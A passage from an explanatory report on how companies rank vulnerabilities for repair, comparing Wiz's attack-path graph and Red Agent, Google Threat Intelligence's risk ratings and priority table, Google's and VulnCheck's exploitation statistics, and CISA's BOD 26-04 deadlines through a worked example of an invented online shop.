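Unknown internal machines are harder to find, since a search from the internet can't reach them. By August 2026, Wiz (2026) had extended the graph to companies' own data centres and to business software such as Microsoft 365, and it could import inventories from other vendors. It was also testing a sensor for developers' computers. These additions help Wiz find more internal machines, but it will probably still miss a server that isn't in any inventory and is at a site nobody has connected to Wiz.

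A correct map can also go out of date. Suppose a contractor opens the warehouse server to the internet to repair a label printer remotely. Attackers can now reach the 9.8 flaw that the company had sensibly postponed, so it needs to be fixed urgently.

Wiz's reachability guide says a changed network rule shows up in seconds to minutes, and that most products reflect a configuration change within 5 to 15 minutes. Complicated chains of roles can take hours to recalculate, and searches for internet-facing assets run hourly to daily. Google also sells an older product, Security Command Center, which also looks for toxic combinations. It simulates attack paths about every six hours, according to Google Cloud's *Toxic combinations and chokepoints overview*.

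A delay of a few minutes in detecting the open firewall is tolerable. A bigger problem is that the company put off the repair when it lowered the finding's priority. If the patch takes weeks to prepare, the company still can't fix the flaw, however quickly it detects the open firewall. It can quickly remove the exposure by closing the firewall again, but only if the business can do without the connection.

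### Attackers already inside and flaws that combine

Isolation from the internet offers little protection once an attacker has stolen an employee's password or broken into another machine on the same network. Wiz acknowledges that internal assets with excessive permissions "can be equally dangerous". In Wiz's data, 30% of cloud environments had at least one exposed machine from which an attacker could move on to something important.

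Defenders may also have very little time to react. According to Google Cloud's e-book, the first intruder's handoff to a second attacker took 22 seconds in 2025, down from 8 hours in the past. A company that waits until it discovers a break-in to raise the priority of its internal flaws will probably be too late.

The Security Graph helps because it traces movement between internal machines as well as entry from outside. Google also recommends dividing the network into segments and controlling access by identity, so that one compromised device doesn't open up everything else (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). Google tests its own systems by simulating AI-driven attacks that start both inside and outside the network. These simulations are a better test of internal flaws than the Red Agent's headline results, which concern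 attacks from outside without a login.

deSouza also argues that AI agents can chain minor flaws so well that the practical difference between a flaw attackers can exploit remotely and one that needs local access "is rapidly disappearing". If that's right, a low score or a need for local access becomes a much weaker reason to postpone a repair. Yet these are among the reasons that companies use to shorten their lists.

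The shop's debugging page and its request-relaying flaw show the difficulty. The firewall rules block direct traffic from the internet to the warehouse server, but the relaying flaw creates a route through the shop that isn't in any firewall rule. The graph can include that route only if someone has found the flaw and recorded what it allows.

The Red Agent can sometimes uncover such a chain by trying it. On a members-only community website, the agent received an error indicating that a request needed a tenant ID. It found an ID in the public login page and the name of the matching request header in the site's browser code. With both, it could read thousands of member records. Wiz says the scan took five minutes. Each clue would have looked harmless if reported separately, which is a good reason to test by attack as well as by scoring.

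Wiz puts findings that don't belong to any known attack path in a separate category called Posture Issues, with owners and deadlines for repair. This is an important safeguard because a lower-ranked finding with a deadline will eventually get fixed even if the graph was wrong about it. If the finding were dropped from the list, it might stay open until an attacker found it.

### What a failed attack shows

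A successful simulated attack is strong evidence that a flaw is real, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it isn't. How much weaker depends on the kind of flaw.

Czarniak separates flaws with a clear outcome from those that depend on what the company intended. If an agent suspects memory corruption, it can feed the program a malformed file and see whether the program crashes. But whether a warehouse manager should be able to read refund records depends on the company's rules, which may be out of date or unwritten. When an attack on this second kind of flaw has no clear result, the agent can't tell whether the flaw was imaginary or the attack was badly built. An agent can also crash an unrelated program and wrongly report success.

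Even so, Czarniak advises teams to discard a ticket automatically if the test fails in the sandbox (an isolated test environment), even when the cause is a syntax error in the test script. This is meant to save time, and Czarniak warns teams to expect false negatives (real flaws that the process misses). But a syntax error in the script gives a team no information about the shop's code. It would be safer to mark such findings as unconfirmed and retry the test, at least for important systems.

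Betz suggests recording confidence as well as severity, and having a different agent or model validate the results. A failed attack would then lower the team's confidence in a finding without changing the estimate of how much harm the flaw could do.

Wiz claims that the Red Agent produces no false positives. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the agent reports what it has proved, but the claim doesn't cover flaws the agent misses. When Wiz made the claim, the agent was scanning more than 150,000 web applications and APIs a week and finding more than 3,000 high and critical risks, or roughly one for every 50 assets. Most assets therefore had no serious findings, but the figures can't show how many of those were safe. Repeated scans help, especially with chatbots, where an attack may fail once and work the next time.

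Even when an agent's attack works, an engineer still has to check how much the flaw matters. Czarniak notes that agents often produce working attacks on genuine flaws that hardly matter, such as one in code that the live program never uses, or one that only an administrator could exploit and that would give them no extra power.

### Tuning the system and skipping the proof

Google Cloud's guide recommends that senior engineers review a small random sample of findings. They look for patterns in the mistakes, clarify which parts of the system should trust which others, and write down what the company counts as a real vulnerability. The team then runs its AI agents on new samples and adjusts the agents' instructions until their decisions match the engineers'.

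The sample should include findings that the system has dismissed or ranked lower, because otherwise nobody will look at them for a while. A small sample may not be enough. If the system wrongly dismisses one finding in every hundred, a random sample of 50 dismissed findings has only about a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Agreement with the engineers doesn't prove that the system is accurate, since they can make the same mistakes as the agent they are tuning.

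The guide also tells teams to skip proving that a flaw is exploitable when a low-risk fix would take less time. Suppose an engineer needs a day to build an image file that triggers the photo-library flaw, while updating the library takes 20 minutes and the returns page passes all its tests afterwards. The shop should then update the library without the proof. If the new version would force developers to rewrite the returns page, spending a day on proof first may be worthwhile.

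Teams should make this comparison before they run the sandbox test. Otherwise, under Czarniak's rule, a failed test could lead them to discard a finding they could have fixed in 20 minutes.

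## Adding evidence of what attackers are exploiting

Wiz's checks show what an attacker could do to a particular company, but not whether anyone is attacking a given flaw. Google keeps its evidence about attackers in a separate product, Google Threat Intelligence, which it is now connecting to Wiz.

### What Google Threat Intelligence collects

Some of the evidence comes from Mandiant, whose investigators learn which flaws intruders used against its clients. Some comes from VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files people submit. VentureBeat reports that Google also uses what it observes while protecting 4 billion devices and 1.5 billion email accounts, along with intelligence that other security researchers share. Since March 2026, Gemini models have also searched the dark web for threats to individual customers. Techzine puts this feature's accuracy at 98% over millions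 of signals a day. If that figure applies to each signal, the feature makes about 20,000 mistakes per million signals.

For each CVE, customers get a report listing the affected products, the available fixes, the attackers known to use the flaw and any exploit files Google has found. Google grades the files because some are harmless demonstrations and others don't work. Researchers also plant fakes to find out which security vendors report on exploit code without analysing it.

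### How Google's risk rating differs from CVSS

Google Threat Intelligence's *Vulnerability report details* sets out the criteria. The Risk Rating is an assessment of the harm an attacker could do to an organisation by exploiting the vulnerability:

- **Low:** little or no security impact, such as a leak of low-value information.
- **Medium:** a real impact, but only if the attacker overcomes a notable obstacle. For example, the flaw may let attackers run code only if a user helps them or they already have elevated privileges.
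- **High:** a direct and notable impact without a major obstacle, such as running code remotely.
- **Critical:** trivial and reliable remote attacks that undermine security at scale. One of Google's examples is Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a very widely used logging library.

CVSS also combines the damage a flaw could cause with the difficulty of exploiting it, but it uses a formula, whereas Google's analysts use their judgement. *Separating the Signal from the Noise*, by Sabel and Semrau, explained the approach in 2020, when Mandiant still belonged to the security company FireEye. Analysts can consider things that a formula handles badly, such as how many organisations use the software. They rated one Chrome flaw High partly because Chrome is so widely used. They rated CVE-2019-12650 lower than the US National Vulnerability Database did, because an attacker needed privileges to exploit it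 and Mandiant had seen no attacks.

Mandiant also used its top rating much less often, rating two vulnerabilities critical for 2016 to 2019 while the national database rated 3,651. Such a rare label is hard to ignore, but its rarity doesn't show that Mandiant chose the right two. Customers also had to rely on the lower ratings to choose among nearly everything else.

Analysts cannot quickly review the thousands of CVEs that arrive each month, so Google uses a Predictive Risk Rating until an analyst gets to a vulnerability. An algorithm calculates this rating from the type of flaw, how an attacker gets in, the likely consequences, the CVSS score and other risk factors. A new flaw's rating therefore depends partly on CVSS, the score it is meant to improve on. Vulnerabilities with a predicted rating of High go to an analyst, so a dangerous flaw that the algorithm underrates may wait longer before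 a human notices the mistake.

### From risk rating to priority

Google records exploitation separately from the Risk Rating, as the Exploitation State, so a flaw can be rated High without anyone exploiting it. Sabel and Semrau wrote that exploitation could inform an analyst's rating but wasn't a primary element of it. "Suspected" means there is some evidence of attacks, and "Reported" means outsiders have described attacks Google hasn't confirmed. "Confirmed" means Google has seen the attacks or verified the reports, and "Wide" means they are happening on a large scale.

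Another field, Exploit Availability, records whether attackers could get working attack code. Google combines all three into a priority from P0, the most urgent, to P4:

| Risk Rating | Wide | Confirmed | Reported | Suspected | No known attacks, but an exploit may exist | No known attacks or exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | P0 | P0 | P0 | P0 | P0 | P0 |
| High | P0 | P0 | P0 | P1 | P1 | P2 |
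| Medium | P0 | P1 | P1 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
| Low | P1 | P1 | P2 | P2 | P3 | P4 |

An exploit "may exist" if the code is public, somebody credibly holds it privately, there is an unverified claim about it, or the attack is so easy that it needs no special code. Google also has a category for cases where attackers have only asked about an exploit or researchers have only tried to write one. This category raises the priority of a High flaw from P2 to P1 but doesn't change the priority of Medium and Low flaws.

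The online shop's photo-library flaw would probably get a High rating, since it lets strangers run commands remotely. On the day it was disclosed, with no known exploit, it would be P2. It would become P1 once criminals started asking for an exploit, and P0 once another retailer reported an attack. The shop's forgotten debugging page would start at P4, and even confirmed attacks would raise it only to P1.

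CVSS has an optional temporal score that accounts for exploit code and fixes, but it can lower the score of a flaw that attackers have exploited. Google's documentation gives the example of CVE-2010-3765, an old Firefox flaw that the hacking group APT19 has used. Its CVSS base score is 9.3, but its temporal score is only 6.9. Google rates it High with confirmed exploitation, so under the rules it is P0.

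That example also shows a weakness in the rules, which don't consider when the attacks happened. A flaw that attackers used in 2010 can have the same priority as one they used last week. A company that still runs a 2010 version of Firefox should replace it, but probably after dealing with the current attack.

The priority, like a CVSS base score, is the same for the shop's public server and its warehouse server. To rank the two servers differently, a company has to combine Google's evidence with a map of its own systems, which is the purpose of the link to Wiz.

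### What Google has connected so far

In its May launch post, Google said Mandiant's role was to supply response plans. Some coverage went further and credited Mandiant's intelligence with the ranking itself. The Decoder's *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks with a platform* more carefully described Mandiant's contribution as experience from real attacks and attributed the assessment of cloud risks to Wiz.

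The link between threat intelligence and exposure data came later. On 7 July 2026, *Drive proactive security, prioritize risks with Google Threat Intelligence and Wiz ASM* (DeBlois and Weiss, 2026) announced that Google had "begun integration efforts" between the two products. Wiz Attack Surface Management (ASM) searches for a customer's exposed domains, addresses and APIs, and tests them for weaknesses. Under the plan, Wiz will send this data to Google Threat Intelligence, which will pick out the exposures attackers are currently exploiting. Google also plans to attach guidance on what intruders usually do next.

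For the shop, Wiz would report that the public upload page runs the flawed library, and Google would link this to a criminal campaign against retailers. The security team could then fix the page first and search the server for the commands those criminals normally run.

DeBlois and Weiss described both functions as future work. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud links Wiz exposure data with threat intel*, suggested that the integration could reduce alert overload, but Google gave no figures. The plan covers only exposures that face outward, so it wouldn't help much with the warehouse server. Data will flow from Wiz to Google Threat Intelligence, but the announcement doesn't mention reordering Wiz's own list of Issues, where many customers will be working.

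Google doesn't appear to have finished the integration. Google Threat Intelligence's *Release Notes* (2026) list eight sets of updates between the announcement and 24 November, and none of the headlines mentions Wiz. A headline can leave out a small feature, but Google would have good reason to advertise this one. Wiz's review of its first six months inside Google mentions the launch of AI Threat Defense but not the link to Google Threat Intelligence.

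In November, Help Net Security reported that Wiz Defend "now integrates" with Google Threat Intelligence. This is a different connection, and it should mainly help with alerts, because Wiz Defend helps teams investigate threats in running systems. The integration doesn't show that Google's evidence now changes the order in which customers repair vulnerabilities.

Customers can already do some of the matching themselves. On 21 July, Google Threat Intelligence released a public preview of "target technology watchlists". A customer enters the technologies it uses and receives alerts about new CVEs in them, each with Google's priority, Risk Rating and Exploitation State. According to *Don't just manage vulnerabilities—anticipate them with new target technology watchlist capabilities* (DeBlois, 2026), customers can set thresholds to silence irrelevant CVEs, and later versions will add links to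 particular attackers and campaigns. The shop could add its photo library to a watchlist today, but it would still need Wiz to find out which copy of the library is public.

### Google's study of which flaws attackers use

Evidence of exploitation can greatly shorten a list of vulnerabilities because so few have any. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the team of analysts behind the product, published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* on 30 September 2026. The paper compares disclosures with observed attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. The group says its review of zero-days in 2025 combines its own research with outside reports it considers reliable, and warns that the data may not include every case.

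Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It observed attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431.

The number of disclosures is an imperfect measure of danger because some organisations assign CVEs almost automatically. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* notes that the Linux kernel alone accounts for about 5,000 CVEs in the study period, and Google saw no exploited zero-days among them. The doubling in disclosures would badly mislead a team that treated every new CVE as an emergency.

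Attacks have increased too, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 in 2026. Zero-days, which attackers exploited before a patch was available, rose from 8 to 11 a month. That leaves about 2.5 a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026 that attackers began exploiting after a patch came out. Google suspects that attackers are using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits more quickly. A ranking system could help against these attacks, because a company can prevent them by installing the right patch in time.

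The study also offers some evidence that the Risk Rating works. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that High-risk flaws make up about 3% of disclosures but accounted for 75 of the 141 exploited vulnerabilities, or 53%. However, analysts can take exploitation into account when they rate a flaw, so they may have set some of these ratings after the attacks began, which would weaken this evidence.

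In 2025, only 22% of exploited vulnerabilities were rated High risk. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) quotes the analysts' explanation that attackers are rapidly building exploits for high-risk flaws. More generous High ratings could also have contributed.

### Why VulnCheck's exploitation rate is six times higher

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the company's researcher Patrick Garrity, puts the ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to new CVEs at 1.4%. This is about six times Google's rate, although the periods overlap. Working backwards from the published rates gives an idea of where the gap comes from:

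| | Google | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Months covered in 2026 | January to August | January to June |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 141 | 495 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | about 18 | about 83 |
| Implied disclosures per month | about 7,600 | about 5,900 |
| Exploitation rate | 0.23% | 1.4% |

VulnCheck's average for disclosures is lower mainly because its report ends before July and August, when more than 10,000 CVEs appeared each month. The lower average explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap is due to VulnCheck counting nearly five times as many exploited vulnerabilities per month.

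Some of the extra cases are older CVEs. VulnCheck includes any CVE first found to be exploited in the half-year, whatever its age, while Google's rate covers vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Of VulnCheck's 495 cases, 148 were more than a year old, including 55 that were more than four years old. VulnCheck's 1.4% is therefore the number of CVEs newly found to be exploited divided by the number newly published, not the chance that a CVE published this year will be exploited.

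Age can't explain the whole difference, because about 190 of VulnCheck's cases involved exploitation before publication or within a month after it. Those cases alone outnumber Google's total, even though VulnCheck's count covers two fewer months. VulnCheck must also be counting attacks that Google doesn't see or doesn't accept as confirmed.

Garrity lists 79 sources that were first to report at least one of VulnCheck's cases, led by Patchstack with 70, CrowdSec with 64 and ShadowServer with 57. Patchstack specialises in WordPress, the website software, and a third of VulnCheck's cases involve WordPress or other content management systems. Google's analysts put more emphasis on corporate break-ins, and 14% of the exploited vulnerabilities in their data affect firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network.

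VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as decoys and records attacks on them. It saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. An attack on a decoy proves that somebody is using an exploit, but not that any company has lost data.

The counts for AI software show the same difference. Google tracked more than 2,000 vulnerabilities in AI-related products over twenty months and confirmed exploitation of only a handful. VulnCheck listed 28 exploited vulnerabilities in such products in six months, and its decoys recorded attacks on 10 of them.

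Both rates will probably change as more evidence comes in. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of exploitation. The 10,740 vulnerabilities disclosed in August had been public for a month at most when Google's study period ended, so attackers may later exploit some of them.

For a company choosing between sources, the difference in coverage matters more than the headline rates. If the online shop runs on WordPress, it would miss a lot by using a source that barely covers plugins. A bank worried about spies might care more about Mandiant's investigations. Google and VulnCheck both sell threat intelligence, so neither source is neutral, but a company can reasonably use one to fill gaps in the other.

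### Whether attackers prefer flaws that AI found

The two companies also reach different conclusions about flaws discovered by AI. Google found that half of the vulnerabilities it identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. It rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries Medium and 39% Low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others.

This is mostly a shift from Low to Medium. The share rated High was 4% for AI-found flaws and 3% for the rest, so nearly all of the AI-found flaws that allow remote code execution must be rated lower. This may be because, under Google's definitions, a flaw that needs a user's help or elevated privileges is only Medium, even if it eventually lets the attacker run code.

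The analysts think the difference arises largely because researchers often point their AI agents at infrastructure and sensitive permission checks. They also warn that public records undercount AI discoveries. CVE entries have no standard label for them, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. The comparison group therefore also contains some AI-found flaws.

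VulnCheck combined data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with Garrity's list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, and found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities, or 1.3%. The overall exploitation rate was 1.4%, so Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws aren't inherently more likely to attract attackers.

The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 1.3% is a share of one particular group of CVEs, while the 1.4% includes attacks on very old ones. Leaving out cases more than a year old would reduce the overall ratio to about 1.0%, slightly below the AI-found rate. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible.

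Google's best example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI research agent discovered. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. This shows that AI can find a flaw attackers are eager to exploit, but it is only one case, and Google describes the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator. Security teams have no good reason yet to rank a finding higher or lower because an AI model found it.

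### New flaws have no history

Threat intelligence helps least with the kinds of findings that AI code scanners produce most often. If a scanner finds a logic error in the shop's private login code, the error will have no CVE, no record of attacks on other companies, and no rating from Google's analysts.

The shop could enter the finding in Google's priority table as having no known attacks and no known exploit, which would make a High-risk flaw P2 and a Medium-risk one P3. But "no known attacks" means something different here than it does for a CVE in popular software, where Google and many others have looked for attacks. Probably nobody except the shop has looked for attacks on its login page.

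Private code may deserve somewhat lower priority than a popular library, where an attacker can use one flaw against thousands of targets. The difference shouldn't be large, because AI agents can look for flaws in a single website with little effort. Wiz's Red Agent needed only minutes to break into the membership site described earlier.

A sensible adjustment would be to count a successful Red Agent attack as an available exploit. If the agent gets past the shop's login page, somebody else could too, so the flaw should be rated at least P1 when its potential impact is High. For private code, the ranking has to rely mostly on Wiz's evidence of whether a flaw can be reached and exploited.

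Knowing attackers' general habits can still help. If attackers regularly target login systems and remote-access tools, a new flaw in one of these deserves more attention than a similar flaw in an internal reporting tool. These habits are much weaker evidence than a confirmed attack on the flaw itself.

### When the evidence arrives too late

Evidence of exploitation often comes too late to help the first victim and others after it. In VulnCheck's data, 116 of the 495 vulnerabilities (23.43%) had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. A company that learned about those flaws from the CVE had no time to patch them before attacks began.

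For most of the other vulnerabilities there was a period when the CVE was public and nobody had reported an attack. Filtering too strictly during that period is risky. One example in Google Threat Intelligence's guide to vulnerability management is a search for High and Critical flaws from the last two months with confirmed exploitation. That search is fine for a report on recent threats but would be a poor permanent filter, because more than half of VulnCheck's cases took longer than two months to show any evidence of exploitation.

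Exploit code can give an earlier warning, though sometimes only slightly earlier. Sabel and Semrau describe a flaw in Citrix networking equipment that became public on 17 December 2019. Somebody released exploit code on 10 January, and within hours Mandiant detected attackers searching for vulnerable machines. A customer who waited for the exploit code before acting had almost no time to respond, and the first patches didn't come out until 20 January.

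AI may make the absence of public exploit code even less reassuring. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes a server on which Google found a group of AI agents called exploit_agent. The agents compared software before and after a security patch, worked out what the patch fixed, and built an exploit for unpatched systems. They could then launch the attack automatically. An attacker with such agents doesn't need to buy an exploit or ask about one on a forum, so Google has fewer chances to notice signs of an attack beforehand.

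It is therefore much safer to move a flaw up the list because attackers are exploiting it than to keep one down because nobody has reported an attack. If criminals are attacking the photo library, the shop should hurry. Even without a reported attack, a stranger can still reach the flaw on the public server and use it to run commands.

Good intelligence can occasionally reveal an exploit before the first large attack. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it early may have prevented this. A list of known exploited vulnerabilities couldn't have given that warning. Only attackers and those close to them can know how many similar exploits Google missed.

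Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to break in. In September, after attackers exploited two zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler products, Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, advised customers to check their systems for signs of a break-in before patching.

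## Setting the order and deadlines for repair

The company still has to turn everything it knows about its findings into one queue with dates attached.

### No published formula

Neither Google nor Wiz appears to have published a formula or weights for setting the order and deadlines of repairs. Google Cloud's guide lists the factors and the products that supply them, but leaves customers to write their own deadlines and rules for exceptions. Wiz's one firm instruction is to start with "Validated External Risk Issues", the exposures it has proved an outsider can exploit. Mandiant's sample formula has weights, but nothing indicates that Wiz uses them. Google's P0-to-P4 table is also explicit, but it doesn't account for the customer's own systems.

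The missing formula matters because the same facts can produce different orders depending on how the scores are combined. Suppose a team scores each flaw from 0 to 10 for reachability, exploitability and business impact. A flaw on a server that attackers can't reach gets 0, 10 and 10, and a modest flaw on a public website gets 10, 5 and 5. Both flaws get 6.7 if the team averages the scores, but if it multiplies them, the first gets 0 and the second gets 250.

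Wiz's accounts of toxic combinations sound closer to multiplication, since a critical Issue needs both a likely break-in and serious consequences. But when scores are multiplied, a zero for reachability makes the whole result zero, and a zero is rarely justified because the map may be wrong or the intruder may already be inside. Customers can't tell from the published material how Wiz handles this.

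### CISA's public rule

The American government published a much more explicit rule two weeks after Google's launch. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix each vulnerability. CISA (2026) also recommends the approach to other organisations. The directive's text, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, sets the deadline by four questions:

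- Can strangers reach the machine over the internet or another public network?
- Is the vulnerability on CISA's KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Does a successful attack give total control, or only partial control? A flaw that reliably reveals login credentials counts as total, while one that only knocks a service offline counts as partial.

Four questions with two answers each make 16 combinations. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, maintains the decision method behind the rule and has published the whole table in machine-readable form. Rearranged from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, it looks like this:

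| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On KEV list, exposed** | 3 days + forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days + forensic triage | 14 days |
| **On KEV list, not exposed** | 3 days + forensic triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Not on KEV list, exposed** | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
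| **Not on KEV list, not exposed** | 60 days | 60 days | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade |

Forensic triage means checking whether somebody has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance says that within a day of the KEV listing, the team should save evidence that would be lost when the machine is switched off, and then apply critical patches. A report on what happened is due within three days.

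The rule has four time limits, and five outcomes if the three-day limit with forensic triage counts separately. Daily Security Review's *CISA BOD 26-04 Mandates 3-Day Patch Window for Federal Agencies* wrongly describes two tiers of three and seven days; the table has no seven-day tier. CERT/CC mentions four outcomes in its introduction but then lists five.

The deadline depends on which of the four criteria a flaw meets. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* says it depends on how many, but two flaws that each meet two criteria can have different deadlines. An exposed flaw that gives total control has a 14-day limit, while an automatable flaw that gives total control has 60 days if it is neither exposed nor on the KEV list. Known exploitation counts for most, since a flaw on the KEV list never gets more than 14 days. In the bottom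 row, the degree of control makes no difference.

The table does not use CVSS. DePinto and Wang point out in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* that the directive also revokes an older one that had made CVSS the main way to set priorities.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive was issued, to start meeting the full set of deadlines. In the meantime, CISA has been setting short deadlines for individual KEV entries. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a deadline two days away in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

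Few organisations are likely to manage this speed. In 2025, according to Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the KEV list and took a median of 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA responds that agencies will save time elsewhere. Its figures are encouraging but come from one large agency, where it found that 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

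### Five findings in three different orders

The online shop can show how these approaches differ. Suppose its security team has five findings, all invented.

The photo library runs on both the public server and the warehouse server, and nobody has reported attacks on it yet. The reporting server, which staff use to analyse sales, has a flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account take full control of it. It can't be reached from the internet, but the public server has an account on it. The shop's own login page has a logic error that lets anyone read every customer's orders, and the Red Agent has proved this by doing it. The shop's product reviews run on a separate public server with a flawed plugin. Attackers are using that flaw on other sites to read and alter some of their data. The reviews server holds only published reviews and has no access to the shop's other systems.

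| Finding | CVSS | Exposed? | On KEV list? | Automatable? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo library, public server | 9.8 | Yes | No | Yes | Total |
| Photo library, warehouse server | 9.8 | No | No | Yes | Total |
| Reporting server | 8.8 | No | No | No | Total |
| Login page | 7.5 (team's estimate) | Yes | No CVE | Yes | Partial |
| Reviews plugin | 6.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |

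The team gets these orders:

| Finding | By CVSS alone | By CISA's rule | By the factors Google names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo library, public server | Joint 1st | Joint 1st (3 days) | 1st |
| Photo library, warehouse server | Joint 1st | 4th (60 days) | 5th |
| Reporting server | 3rd | 5th (next upgrade) | 4th |
| Login page | 4th | No deadline; 3rd if treated like a CVE (14 days) | 2nd |
| Reviews plugin | 5th | Joint 1st (3 days) | 3rd |

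The last column is a judgement, since there are no weights to calculate it from. A sensible team could swap some of the places.

The public copy of the photo library comes first under every method, because an outside attacker can reach it, take over the server and move on to customer data.

The warehouse copy falls much lower in the repair order. Three of CISA's four answers describe the vulnerability itself, so they are the same for both copies, and the difference in exposure alone moves the deadline from 3 days to 60. Google's factors put the warehouse copy last because there is no known route to its server, and the server holds only stock records and photographs.

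The reviews plugin moves the other way, from last to joint first under CISA's rule, because attackers are already exploiting its flaw and can reach the shop's copy. That ranking depends on which list of exploited flaws the team uses. CISA's list omits many flaws that VulnCheck's includes, and it might well omit one in a website plugin. If only VulnCheck had listed the flaw, the deadline in CISA's table would be 14 days.

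The plugin drops to third under Google's factors because an attacker would gain so little from it. Both the plugin and the login flaw would be P1 in Google Threat Intelligence's table if the shop rates the login flaw High and counts the Red Agent's success as an available exploit. The login flaw then ranks higher on business impact, because every customer's order history matters more than some reviews. It would also be reasonable to give more weight to current attacks and put the plugin second.

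The login page flaw fits CISA's rule least well, because the directive identifies vulnerabilities by CVE and so sets no deadline for flaws in private code. A list of CVEs sorted by CVSS would also leave it out, and it appears in the first column only because the team scored it. If the team answers CISA's questions anyway, the flaw gets 14 days. It would get 3 days if it also revealed customers' passwords, because that counts as total control. A company that scans its own code with AI will have a lot of findings like this one, and it would have to extend CISA's table to cover them.

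The reporting server comes last under CISA's rule, even though it is one step behind a server that strangers can take over. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* criticizes the table more generally for scoring one CVE at a time when attackers combine them. In its example, an attacker combines a flaw in an exposed web server with one in Windows' login system inside the network. Google Cloud's guide tells companies to define critical risk by attack paths as well as single vulnerabilities, so the reporting server moves above the warehouse server in the last column.

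CISA concentrates on exposed machines because, it says, intruders inside a network mostly use stolen credentials and bad configurations instead of product flaws, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026). Dividing the network and requiring stronger logins would therefore help more than faster patching. This is a fair argument about networks in general, but a poor reason to ignore a particular attack path that the company can already see.

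The shop doesn't have to fix vulnerabilities in order of importance. If updating the plugin takes ten minutes and repairing the login page takes three days, the shop should update the plugin first.

Companies can also use both approaches. Wiz has added filters for CISA's four questions and sorts findings by the directive's deadlines. Companies can then treat CISA's deadline as the latest acceptable date and fix a vulnerability sooner if the attack path or the sensitivity of the data gives them reason to. Using business context to extend CISA's deadlines would be riskier, and federal agencies aren't allowed to do it.

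### Who judges business impact

CISA's table measures what an attacker could do to a machine but doesn't account for the machine's purpose. According to Security Magazine, the agency's earlier decision guide also included a vulnerability's effect on an organisation's mission and the public's well-being. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* still includes harm to people and to the organisation's mission.

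The simpler version is easier to enforce, because an agency can't get a later deadline by calling a system unimportant. CISA can also supply three of the four answers itself. The directive says CISA does this for every CVE, but VulnCheck, which sells such data, found these answers for only 45.8% of CVEs.

For an exposed flaw outside the KEV list, the missing answers determine whether the deadline is 3 days or 60. Until somebody has checked, the safest default is to assume that an attack can be automated and gives total control. That would put many exposed flaws in the 3-day tier, so a team using this default needs people who can check them quickly.

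A company that follows Google's approach has to judge business impact for itself. Google Cloud recommends a committee with a defined way of making decisions and support from the security, development, operations and business teams. The committee would do better to rate each business service in advance, such as the shop's checkout or its reviews, and give each finding the rating of the service it affects. This takes fewer decisions than debating every finding, since a company with 10,000 findings might have only 50 services.

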